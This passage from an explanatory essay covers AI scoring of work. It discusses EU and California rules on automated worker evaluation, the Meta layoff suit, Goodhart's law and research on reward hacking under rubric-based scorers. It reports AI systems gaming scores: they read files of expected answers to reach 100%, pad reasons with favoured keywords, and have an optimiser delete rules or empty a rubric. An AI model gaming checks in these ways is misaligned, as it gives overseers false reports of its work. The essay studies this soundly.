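That suggestion is close to the editing test. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out answering with only the rubric, since a rubric records what the company wanted the scorer to do. This is an inference from a credit case, and no court has yet had to decide whether a language model's rationale would satisfy the rule. If a European contact centre's software automatically withheld the bonus from the adviser with 158 passes, her employer could truthfully tell her that two more passes would have earned it, but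 that wouldn't help her contest the decision. She would need to know what would have changed the verdict on particular conversations.

The EU's AI Act goes further for work and education. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate workers' performance, influence promotion or dismissal, or grade students. Organisations must have competent people oversee these systems, and employers must tell workers before using one. These duties don't apply until 2 December 2027, because an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

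California has chosen a narrower rule. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed a group of laws that, in the words of CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, "ban employers from relying on AI to decide to fire someone". The details are less sweeping. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026), the "No Robo Bosses Act" (SB 947) applies from 1 July 2027 and sets conditions for an employer that relies "primarily" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone:

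- A person must corroborate the system's output from the information behind it or from other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews.
- If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision.
- The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact.
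- The employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

So the adviser could learn which conversations counted against her, but the summary of the Act mentions no right to know what caused each verdict. Human review may be more useful to her because, like re-marking an essay in Texas, it can overturn a bad score without anyone finding out how the score came about. The reviewer has to read the conversation itself, because the AI scorer's rationale will sound plausible whether or not the score is right.

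The Act also wouldn't help with the missed bonus, because it covers only discipline and dismissal. A bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025 covered evaluations and promotions as well.

### The lawsuit against Meta

A case in California shows how hard a score is to challenge when the employer denies having used one. In May 2026 Meta announced that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its staff. Two months later, 26 current and former employees sued. According to Mondaq's *AI On The Layoff List* (2026), they allege that Meta chose whom to lay off with the help of AI systems that drew on keystroke monitoring, records of how much each employee used AI tools, and algorithm-assisted performance rankings.

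People on medical or parental leave type nothing and use no AI tools, so the plaintiffs argue that the scores penalised them for taking legally protected leave. They don't allege that Meta gave the software any medical information. ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers* reports that one plaintiff lost her job during approved pregnancy leave, two days before she gave birth.

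The contact centre could treat people this way even with a flawless scorer. If somebody sets the payroll software to require 160 passes instead of a pass rate of 80%, an adviser who was ill for half the month and passed on 90 of her 100 conversations will miss the bonus. She would need to challenge the choice of what to count, because every verdict could be correct and every rationale faithful.

Meta denies the allegations, saying that people made all the decisions and that it didn't use employees' AI usage to choose whom to lay off, according to The Standard's *if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part* (2026). Its lawyer told the court that the claim rested on "speculation and conjecture", as Courthouse News' *No immediate relief for Meta workers claiming AI fired them* reported. Individual stories can't settle the matter, because a layoff of 8,000 people will include some who are on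 leave whatever the method. It would be better to compare how often Meta selected people on leave and people at work in similar jobs. The plaintiffs don't have those figures, and their lawyers said in a joint statement quoted by The Standard that Meta "holds virtually all the relevant information".

In July Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. Meta had stated unequivocally that it didn't use AI to choose these workers, and the plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary because, he wrote, "they were not in the rooms where it happened". He said he might reconsider if they found such evidence. According to Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, he was still not persuaded on 24 August that they were likely to win. The judge was considering only whether to protect the jobs in the meantime, so none of this settles whether Meta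 used AI scores.

He suggested that the claims belong in arbitration, the private process the employees had agreed to use for disputes, where they can ask for an independent audit of the layoffs. MLex's *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees* (2026) reports that Meta took the same view in its court filing, arguing that the plaintiffs could seek everything they wanted in the arbitrations they had already begun. But arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, an employment lawyer not involved in the case, said in a Reuters report republished by The Standard that even an employee who proved a system discriminatory couldn't share the proof with colleagues.

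California's new law might not have changed much here. It requires an employer to corroborate a score and give notice only if the employer relied primarily on the system, and only the employer knows whether it did.

### How much of the rubric should staff see?

A company that publishes its full rubric makes the score easier to contest but also easier to game. An adviser who has read the rubric can argue that a verdict doesn't follow it, and the one with 158 passes needs to win only two such arguments. She can also tailor what she writes to the scorer. A column in the Hindustan Times advises workers to enter every call and meeting in their calendars, because some productivity trackers check calendars.

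Keeping the rubric secret protects against gaming less than it appears to. In Wahi's system, an automatic optimiser raised the pass rate for written reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adding keywords that the scorer rewarded, with no gain in accuracy. It found the keywords from feedback, without being told what they were. Fifty advisers who see 10,000 verdicts a month between them could also work out much of the rubric. Secrecy would also leave honest advisers with nothing to base an appeal on.

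The risk also depends on the criterion. "Gave the correct price" is fairly safe to publish if the scorer has the current price list, because the easiest way to meet it is to give the correct price. "Confirmed that the fix worked" is riskier, because an adviser can paste "Glad that's sorted!" into every chat. The what-if explanation suggested by the Court of Justice has the same drawback, because telling an adviser that she would have passed with a confirmation shows her which sentence to add next time.

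The manager could publish the criteria and their weights, and show each adviser her failed conversations with the rationales, but keep the exact wording of the scorer's instructions private. If an adviser disputes a verdict, an independent reviewer could see those instructions and run the editing test. The adviser would have to trust the reviewer, because she still couldn't check the scorer herself. The EU court's ruling on trade secrets is similar, in that a company that wants to protect its method must show it to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

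## Why does a score stop tracking quality once it is rewarded?

When only careful advisers end a chat with "Glad that's sorted!", the phrase is a fair sign that the customer's broadband works. Once a bonus depends on the phrase, careless advisers type it too, so it no longer indicates which advisers are careful. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, noticed a similar breakdown in monetary policy.

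In the early 1970s, many central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. Of the several ways to measure that amount, each bank tended to target the one that had followed incomes, and so inflation, most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In his own account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. He adds that authorities often want to show that they met their targets, and may ignore manipulation for that reason. A manager who has promised her director a pass rate of 80% may ignore manipulation for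 the same reason.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes a related law by the American psychologist Donald Campbell. Campbell argued that the more people rely on a social indicator for decisions, the stronger the temptation to falsify it and the more likely it is to damage the activity it was meant to track. His law goes further than Goodhart's because it predicts damage to the work as well as to the number. One of his examples was the share of crimes that police solve. To raise it, some police forces offered burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other burglaries, including some they probably hadn't committed.

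A score can lose some of its value when it is rewarded and still be useful. The best-known description of the problem, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote about audits of British universities in 1997, is therefore too strong if taken literally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." How much value a score loses depends on why it diverges from quality.

### Four mechanisms

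Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect score. Suppose the manager promotes the adviser with the highest pass rate. That adviser is probably good, but she has probably also had more than her share of lucky verdicts, because skill and luck both raise the pass rate. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone.

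In extremal Goodhart, the pursuit of high scores leads to work unlike anything the manager saw when she checked the scorer. In her calibration sample, advisers' explanations ran from 50 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better. Advisers who want the bonus start writing 600 words. The scorer still gives higher marks for length, but customers stop reading. Manheim and Garrabrant give two possible causes. The scorer may have learned a rough rule that only works for ordinary lengths, or the relationship between length and quality may itself change beyond some point. *Embedded Agency* argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because the change can be abrupt.

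Causal Goodhart can result from the manager's own actions. She notices that chats ending with a written summary of the fix score higher and lead to fewer repeat calls. Advisers write these summaries when they have found the fault, and finding the fault is what prevents the repeat calls. When she has the software add a summary to every chat, the pass rate goes up, but customers ring back as often as before.

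Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Similarly, an adviser who needs 160 passes out of 200 could reset a customer's password, close the chat and ask him to open another one for his second device. She would get two passes from one easy problem, and the centre would have more conversations to handle. She could also transfer disputed bills to a colleague, which would raise her pass rate without improving anyone's service.

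These mechanisms often occur together. Only the adversarial one requires advisers to work against the manager's aims, so a pass rate that stops tracking repeat calls doesn't by itself show that anyone has cheated.

### The best of a hundred

The regressional effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the manager has the AI scorer mark 100 versions of a new chatbot in order to choose one. Their true quality averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 5. Each score is the true quality plus an independent error, also with a standard deviation of 5. Quality and error both follow a bell curve.

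The highest-scoring version will get about 88 on average, which is 3.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean. Its expected quality is only about 79, or 1.8 standard deviations above. The formula is:

expected quality above average = score above average × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Because the two variances are equal here, half of the apparent advantage is real and half is error. None of the versions was designed to exploit the scorer.

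The manager still made a good choice. A random pick would average 70 and the truly best version about 82.5, and choosing by score gets her about 70% of that gain. But she shouldn't promise her director that the chatbot's true quality is 88.

If the error was chance variation between runs, the winner's score will drop to about 79 the next time she tests it, and she may wrongly conclude that the supplier has changed something. If the error was a lasting bias, for example towards apologetic language, the chatbot will keep scoring 88, and she won't learn that it deserves 79 unless an expert grades its conversations.

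Manheim and Garrabrant stress that every imperfect measure has this gap. But *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because statisticians can adjust for it by moving each score towards the average, with less reliable scores moved further.

This adjustment can change a ranking. Suppose the centre's average pass rate is 76% and advisers' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. A new adviser passes 19 of her first 20 conversations (95%), and an experienced one passes 176 of 200 (88%). The standard deviation due to luck alone is about 9.5 points for a rate based on 20 conversations and 3 points for one based on 200. The formula therefore keeps 21% of the new adviser's lead over the average and 73% of the experienced adviser's. Their estimated true rates are 80% and 85%, so the experienced adviser is probably better despite having the lower pass rate.

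### When harder selection backfires

When a score's errors follow a bell curve, picking the highest scorer from more candidates always improves the choice, although the gap between score and quality keeps growing. Adding candidates can make the choice worse with other kinds of error.

Suppose the chatbot drafts several replies to each customer and sends the one with the highest score. True quality again averages 70 with a standard deviation of 5. One scorer makes the bell-curve errors described above. The other scores 99% of replies without error but gives a random 1% of them 100 points, perhaps because of an odd phrase. No reply deserves 100. The table shows the average true quality of the replies sent.

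| Drafts per customer | Scorer with bell-curve errors | Scorer with rare false 100s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 75.4 | 77.0 |
| 25 | 76.9 | 77.6 |
| 100 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| 1,000 | 81.5 | 70.0 |

With 10 drafts, the scorer with rare false 100s does better because it is usually exact. With 100 drafts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets a false 100, and that draft wins even if it is ordinary. With 1,000 drafts, a draft with a false 100 wins almost every time, so the customer effectively receives a random draft.

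The outcome depends on how common very large errors are. If errors follow a bell curve, very large ones are so rare that an extreme score still partly reflects high quality. If large errors are common enough, they account for nearly all of the top scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed the same basic model, in which a score is quality plus error. They found only a weak effect when errors follow a bell curve. When errors follow a power law, which makes extreme values fairly common, and very large errors are more common than very high quality, higher scores go with lower quality among the top scorers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality.

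A random calibration sample can easily miss this problem. Among 200 replies, the supervisor would find about two false 100s, and the scorer would look very accurate. If she instead graded the 100 highest-scoring replies out of 10,000, she would find that nearly all were ordinary. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a paper on training language models with such scores, similarly argues that accuracy among the best answers matters more than average accuracy.

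### What a bonus does to effort

A bonus changes how people work, whereas selection only chooses among work that already exists. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard economic account of the bonus's effect, using an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others.

In a simple version for the contact centre, an adviser can raise her score by *q* points through better service and by *g* points through gaming. Each extra point is harder to gain than the last, so the costs to her are c_q·q²/2 and c_g·g²/2. If the bonus is worth *b* to her for each point of score, she chooses *q* and *g* to maximise:

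b × (q + g) − c_q·q²/2 − c_g·g²/2

She keeps improving her service until the next point would cost her as much as it earns, and she does the same with gaming. That gives *q* = b/c_q and *g* = b/c_g, so:

real share of the gain = c_g / (c_q + c_g)

If gaming the score takes a quarter of the effort of improving service, one fifth of the increase in the score comes from better service. A rise from 76% to 86% on the dashboard is then two points of better service and eight points of gaming. Doubling the bonus would double both the improvement and the gaming.

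Service does improve in this version, so a manager who considers the gaming harmless might be satisfied, even though she pays for ten points and gets two. But this version assumes that gaming takes nothing away from real work. That is plausible for pasting a phrase, which takes a second, but not for persuading customers to open a second chat.

Suppose instead that the adviser's working week is fixed. An hour of careful work raises her true pass rate, and therefore her score, by one point, while an hour of gaming raises only her score, by four points. If she moves two hours from careful work to gaming, her score rises from 76% to 82% (minus 2, plus 8) and her true pass rate falls by two points. The bonus has now made the service worse, although the dashboard looks much as it did in the first version.

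Holmstrom and Milgrom used this kind of reasoning to explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures and staff who respond strongly to incentives. An adviser on a fixed wage has no reason to take time away from careful work to game the score. The argument assumes that she will do some careful work without a bonus, perhaps out of pride or because a supervisor would notice if she didn't.

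### When honest work pays best

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) are more optimistic in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* They point out that not every response to a score is gaming, since a student who studies for a test raises his mark by learning the material. Similarly, an adviser gives better service if she reads in the rubric that she must confirm the fix and then waits while the customer checks his connection.

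Their model also assumes a fixed amount of effort, as in the earlier case where the bonus did damage. The evaluator can't see how people spend that effort and has to judge them by the results. In the main example, a teacher grades a test and some homework, and the student can study or cheat. With Kleinberg and Raghavan's numbers, an hour of each activity adds the following points.

| Activity | Test | Homework |
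|---|---|---|
| Studying | 2 | 2 |
| Cheating on the test | 3 | 0 |
| Copying homework answers | 0 | 3 |

Suppose an hour of studying raises a student's test and homework marks by 2 points each, while an hour of cheating raises only one of them, by 3 points. If the grade depends only on the test, cheating raises it faster. If the grade is the average of the two marks, an hour of studying adds 2 points and an hour of either kind of cheating adds 1.5, so the student studies, even though cheating is still the fastest way to raise either mark alone. If each further hour adds as many points as the first, studying remains the better choice as long as each mark counts for between one-third and two-thirds of the grade.

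Whether any grading rule can work depends on how much time cheating saves. To replace one hour of studying without losing marks, the student needs 2/3 of an hour of cheating on the test and 2/3 of an hour of copying homework, a total of 80 minutes. That is longer than an hour, so cheating saves him no time. If the total were less than an hour, no rule that gives better grades for better marks could persuade him to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that if any such rule can produce the effort the teacher wants, a simple weighted sum can too, so managers gain nothing in this respect from a more complicated formula.

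The contact-centre manager could combine the AI score with the share of customers who don't ring back within a week. Solving the customer's problem improves both measures. Pasting in phrases improves only the score, and telling customers to wait ten days before ringing improves only the call-back figure. But if each trick is four times as productive as honest work, advisers can match an hour of honest work with 15 minutes of each trick, or half an hour in total, so changing the weights won't help. With four measures, each needing its own trick, gaming would take as long as honest work. A fifth would make it take longer, so honest work would be the better choice.

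This calculation assumes that each measure requires a separate trick. Adding three more lines to the AI scorer's rubric probably wouldn't be enough, because a warm, confident tone might raise the marks on all of them. The additional measures should come from outside the AI scorer, such as repeat calls or refunds.

The model also assumes that people calculate correctly and that the evaluator knows how each activity affects each measure, which a manager will rarely know in such detail. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes some of these assumptions by studying people who don't fully understand the rule. It also covers pass-or-fail rules, under which people aim for a good chance of passing instead of always trying to raise their score. With a bonus at 160 passes, for example, an adviser who reaches 160 in the third week has no financial reason to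 handle the rest of the month's conversations well.

### The overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how quality rises and then falls as a language model is pushed towards higher scores. The models were from the GPT-3 family and are long out of date, but the curves are still the usual reference point.

The score came from a reward model, a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges and called its output the "gold" score. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of the large model's comparisons, then optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

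They applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, repeated training changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

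The gold score starts at zero. The distance *d* measures how far the model's answers have moved from where they started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α reflects how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β reflects how strongly it lowers it later.

For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α / 2β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would come from picking the best of about 150 answers, and picking from 60,000 would lose about a third of the gain. The researchers worked out the formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted the results well when they then tested it on up to 60,000.

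Regressional Goodhart alone can't explain the downward turn. If quality and error both follow bell curves, as in the example of the 100 chatbots, expected quality always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the model produces answers unlike those the proxy learned from. They considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, so they didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, but they warned that the formulas might fail for stronger models.

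Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Of the two model sizes compared, the larger gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. A penalty for moving too far from the original model had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier.

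Gao and colleagues also calculated the effect of retraining the proxy on fresh judgements several times during optimisation. Under simplifying assumptions, *k* rounds of retraining would add β × d × log *k* to the final gold score. Retraining would reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the regressional loss.

The experiment's one large gap is that its gold score came from a model. If that model's scores didn't match what people wanted, the curves wouldn't show it.

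### What later studies found

The curve for reinforcement learning also fit methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), it described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to human ones, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse, so blocking one known shortcut, such as padding, doesn't necessarily stop the decline in quality.

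By 2026 many developers were training models on the verdicts of an AI scorer with a written rubric, much like the contact centre's. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score in that setting as:

score = true quality + bias + noise

"Reward hacking" is the usual term for gaming by an AI system. It means that during training, the average bias in the system's scores rises while the average true quality of its output stays the same or falls. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can observe true quality directly. Averaging many scores removes the noise but not the bias, which grows as the system learns what the scorer overrates.

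A written rubric doesn't prevent this. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites 2026 findings that models learn to satisfy a rubric to the letter while their answers get worse overall, and that they exploit the AI scorer's hidden biases. Wahi's keyword-adding optimiser did much the same without retraining any model. *RubricArmor* tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains twice on the same rubric.

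*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the drift directly with the false-pass rate, the share of bad work that the scorer passes. The paper treats this rate as a sign of how far a scorer has slipped towards "rewarding form over outcome". If advisers in the contact centre learn tricks that get more of their bad conversations past the scorer, the dashboard figure rises with no change in the true pass rate, as in the earlier example of falling specificity. To find the cause, the supervisor would have to grade a fresh random sample and count how many of the bad conversations the scorer had passed.

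## What happens when AI systems are tuned to a score?

Suppose the contact centre also runs a chatbot, and the manager wants it to pass more often. An engineer sets up a program that rewrites the chatbot's instructions, runs the new version on 100 stored customer requests and has the AI scorer grade the results. The program keeps the new instructions if the pass rate goes up and restores the old ones if it goes down, then tries another change. It can repeat this fifty times overnight without anyone reading a conversation.

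The program that makes the changes is an optimiser, and it is often a language model too. Some optimisers only rewrite instructions, while others retrain the model with reinforcement learning. Both kinds keep changes that raise the score, whether the chatbot has improved or the scorer has erred in its favour.

### A field report from contract review

Wahi ran loops like this at work for several months in 2026 and catalogued eleven ways the scores went wrong. The evidence comes from ten sets of test cases, with 9 to 100 cases each. In nine, AI systems reviewed contracts and other legal documents. In the tenth, the loop tuned the code scorer described earlier to bring its marks closer to the reference labels. All the models came from one family, each pass rate comes from a single run, and the software is private, so outsiders can't repeat the work. Wahi's report is good evidence that these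 failures happen, but not of how often they happen.

The code scorer overrated tidy programs. One program kept requesting memory and never released it, so it would crash under sustained load. The scorer gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while a human expert gave it 1. The scorer also gave a 4 to the program mentioned earlier, whose error handling it called defensive, even though that program had live passwords written into its code. An optimiser can exploit a steady preference for neat names, though Wahi doesn't describe this happening.

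The keyword-adding optimiser mentioned earlier, which raised a pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% with no gain in accuracy, did find such a preference. The scorer was checking whether the system's written reasons matched those of human reviewers, and the optimiser began every reason with a standard opening full of the scorer's favoured terms. (Wahi doesn't say how many reasons the scorer graded, and the two percentages don't both fit the size of any single suite, so the exact size of the jump is uncertain.)

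In another failure, the optimiser replaced the code scorer's whole rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the scorer wrote loose prose that ordinary software couldn't read, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the loop chose the empty rubric. This can happen when a scorer is lenient. If the experts' marks are 2, 3 and 4 and the scorer gives 4, 4 and 5, its average error is 1.33 points, while a 3 for everything has an average error of 0.67. Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but a table in the same report lists it among the changes that automatic checks rejected.

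The contact centre could make the same mistake. If its software counts unreadable verdicts as passes, and a new instruction makes a random fifth of the verdicts unreadable, the pass rate rises from 76% to about 81%.

A wrong reference label did more lasting damage. The software that turned reviewers' feedback into labels looked for a particular piece of text and, when that was missing, recorded the contract as compliant, whatever the reviewer had written. The AI system correctly pointed out that one contract lacked legally required tax clauses, but the scorer marked this wrong because the contract was labelled compliant. The optimiser then deleted the rules about tax clauses from the system's instructions. The bad label would have affected only one case if the manager had just been measuring the system, but because the optimiser acted on the score, the system lost the ability to catch missing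 tax clauses in any contract.

The largest false scores came from systems that could open files from earlier tests containing the expected answers, not from the scorer's preferences. One such system scored 100% on a suite of 47 contract cases. After Wahi removed the files and the system's tools, it scored 68.1%, or 32 out of 47. The same thing happened on five other suites. All six reported 100%, while the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%, so the score could no longer be used to tell a poor system from a good one. The clean figures may be slightly low, because in one clean test a few cases timed out when the instructions told the system to open files it could no longer reach. The cheating was discovered because the systems passed a badly written case whose expected answer no honest reading could produce.

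Tuning a scorer to a few labels can also make it look more accurate than it is. Wahi adjusted the code scorer until it matched the human marks exactly on 80% of a 15-directory subset. With the same instructions, it matched only 51.9% of the labels on all 54 directories. If the 15 are among the 54, the scorer matched about 41% of the other 39. Some of that gap may come from the labels, since a model made most of them.

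On the largest suite, tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the cases the optimiser could see and by 10.5 points on 19 cases it could not. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim of general improvement. But the second gain amounts to two cases, and re-running an unchanged suite could change the result by one. The same scorer also graded both groups, so a system that had only learned to produce what that scorer rates highly would have improved on both.

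### What a second grader finds

Researchers can separate the two kinds of improvement more clearly by having a grader not used in training mark the same answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, GPT-4o-mini scored a small language model's answers to medical and science questions against lists of criteria, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Every 20 training steps, the researchers tested the model on questions from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers. Claude costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is why developers tend to use cheaper graders for training.

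| Marks on the test questions | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Training scorer, average late in training | 68.5% | 87.6% |
| Independent scorer, average late in training | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Independent scorer, best mark at any point | 31.2% | 67.5% |

Claude may simply be a stricter grader, so the gap between the first two rows doesn't prove gaming. But a grader that was always 30 points stricter would still show a rise whenever the answers improved. Here the training scorer's marks kept rising after Claude's had begun to fall, as in the overoptimisation curves. Some of the fall is luck, since the highest of 30 noisy marks is usually a bit too high. That could explain much of the three-point drop in medicine, but hardly the 17-point drop in science. On the questions used for training, the model's average reward late in training was about 98% in medicine and 95% in science, so a developer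 who looked only at these rewards would have thought the model was almost perfect.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the scorer and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to get credit and asked three leading models whether the answers met them. They counted a credit as false only if all three rejected it.

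With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the share of false credits rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credits were for things that weren't in the output. With the better scorer, the share stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science.

The two scorers made the same kinds of mistake, though the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was merely on the right topic. A contact-centre rubric with a line such as "explained the charge and offered a refund" is vulnerable to the first mistake, because an adviser could pass by doing only one of the two.

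A better scorer therefore helps a great deal, but it can't correct a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the better scorer with those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

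The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could be bloated or wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that this explanation rests on correlations. They also ran each training set-up only once, and their graders were models, although the panel agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with one another.

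That last reservation matters because AI graders can share a weakness. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues trained smaller models to imitate the marks of a reference grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these scorers gave a mark straight away, while others reasoned in writing first. Models trained against the first kind showed the usual pattern, in which marks from the training scorer rose while marks from the reference grader fell.

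Models trained against the reasoning scorers got very high scores from the reference grader, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to write a kind of answer that AI scorers overrate. One small Llama model beat its comparison model about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark, which placed it above much stronger models. The benchmark's grader, GPT-4.1, had played no part in the training. A high score from a second AI grader is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and a person still needs to read some of the work.

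Checking the scorers on a fixed sample would not have revealed the problem. After fine-tuning, the two kinds of scorer agreed with the reference grader almost equally well, yet they led to very different models. A scorer can therefore do well on the contact centre supervisor's 200 conversations and still be a bad target for tuning a chatbot.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the scorer to study how it leads to gaming during training. In the earlier experiments, the scorers' errors were not deliberately chosen.

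Training on a rubric can also produce real gains. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a system that finds documents and writes answers from them. Training on a rubric is bound to raise the rubric score, so the researchers ignored that score and judged the result with graders from other model families that never saw the rubric. Adding the rubric to the training raised one measure of answer quality from 0.743 to 0.755 and another from 0.637 to 0.648. The gains are small, but every independent measure improved in every version they tried. The graders were again models, so Liu and colleagues' warning applies here too.

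### When the scorer is part of the system

An engineer might reasonably put the contact centre's AI scorer inside the chatbot, so that the chatbot keeps drafting each response until a draft passes. Suppose 60% of drafts are good and, as before, the scorer passes 90% of good drafts and 30% of bad ones. Of every 100 drafts, it passes 54 good ones and 12 bad ones, so about 82% of the responses customers receive are good (54 out of 66), compared with 60% without the scorer.

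If the same scorer also produces the monthly pass rate, though, the dashboard shows 100%, leaving aside differences between runs. It would also show 100% for a worse chatbot that got only 40% of its drafts right, even though just 67% of that chatbot's responses would be good. The pass rate therefore no longer measures the quality of the service, even though the scorer has improved it.

*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* illustrates the problem using BM25, an old keyword-search method. If everyone agreed to call a document relevant whenever BM25 ranked it in the top 20, BM25 would get a perfect score, but nobody would conclude it was a perfect search engine.

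Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, measured the effect of tuning to an AI score on 60 search systems that teams had entered in a public competition. Human assessors and an AI scorer called Umbrela had both graded the systems' results, and their grades disagreed about which system was better in only about 8% of pairs. The researchers then used Umbrela to reorder each system's results, with the documents it rated highest at the top. This improved the results, according to the human assessors' grades. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, its grades disagreed with the humans' on 18% of pairs. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with the humans'.

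The disagreement was worst among the top 20 systems, the ones an organisation would choose between. A system can also be tuned to a score without anyone intending it. According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Microsoft retrains parts of its Bing search engine on labels from language models, so evaluating Bing with a similar model would partly measure how well it had learned that kind of model's judgements.

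A system can get nearly perfect marks if its developers know enough about the evaluation. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a report-writing system. Human assessors had listed the facts that each report should contain, and an AI scorer counted how many appeared and checked the citations. When the researchers gave their system the list and the scorer's instructions, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. They then compared one of these reports with one from the ordinary version. They couldn't agree on which contained more relevant facts, although one researcher found the citations in the tuned report more trustworthy.

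Their entries in a 2025 competition suggested the same. They removed sentences that failed the scorer's citation check, and the automatic citation score rose from 0.83 to 0.99, with every version of the system at 0.97 or above. In another part of the competition, where humans checked the citations, scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. The tasks differed, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the human graders still found differences that the automatic score no longer showed.

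*When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues that hiding the scorer's instructions or using several scorers gives only partial protection, because developers can also build anything in the evaluator into the system. It argues that fresh human judgement is the one thing they can't build in. That seems right for careful grading of new work, but developers can train in bulk on human reactions that are easy to collect.

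### The ChatGPT update that pleased too much

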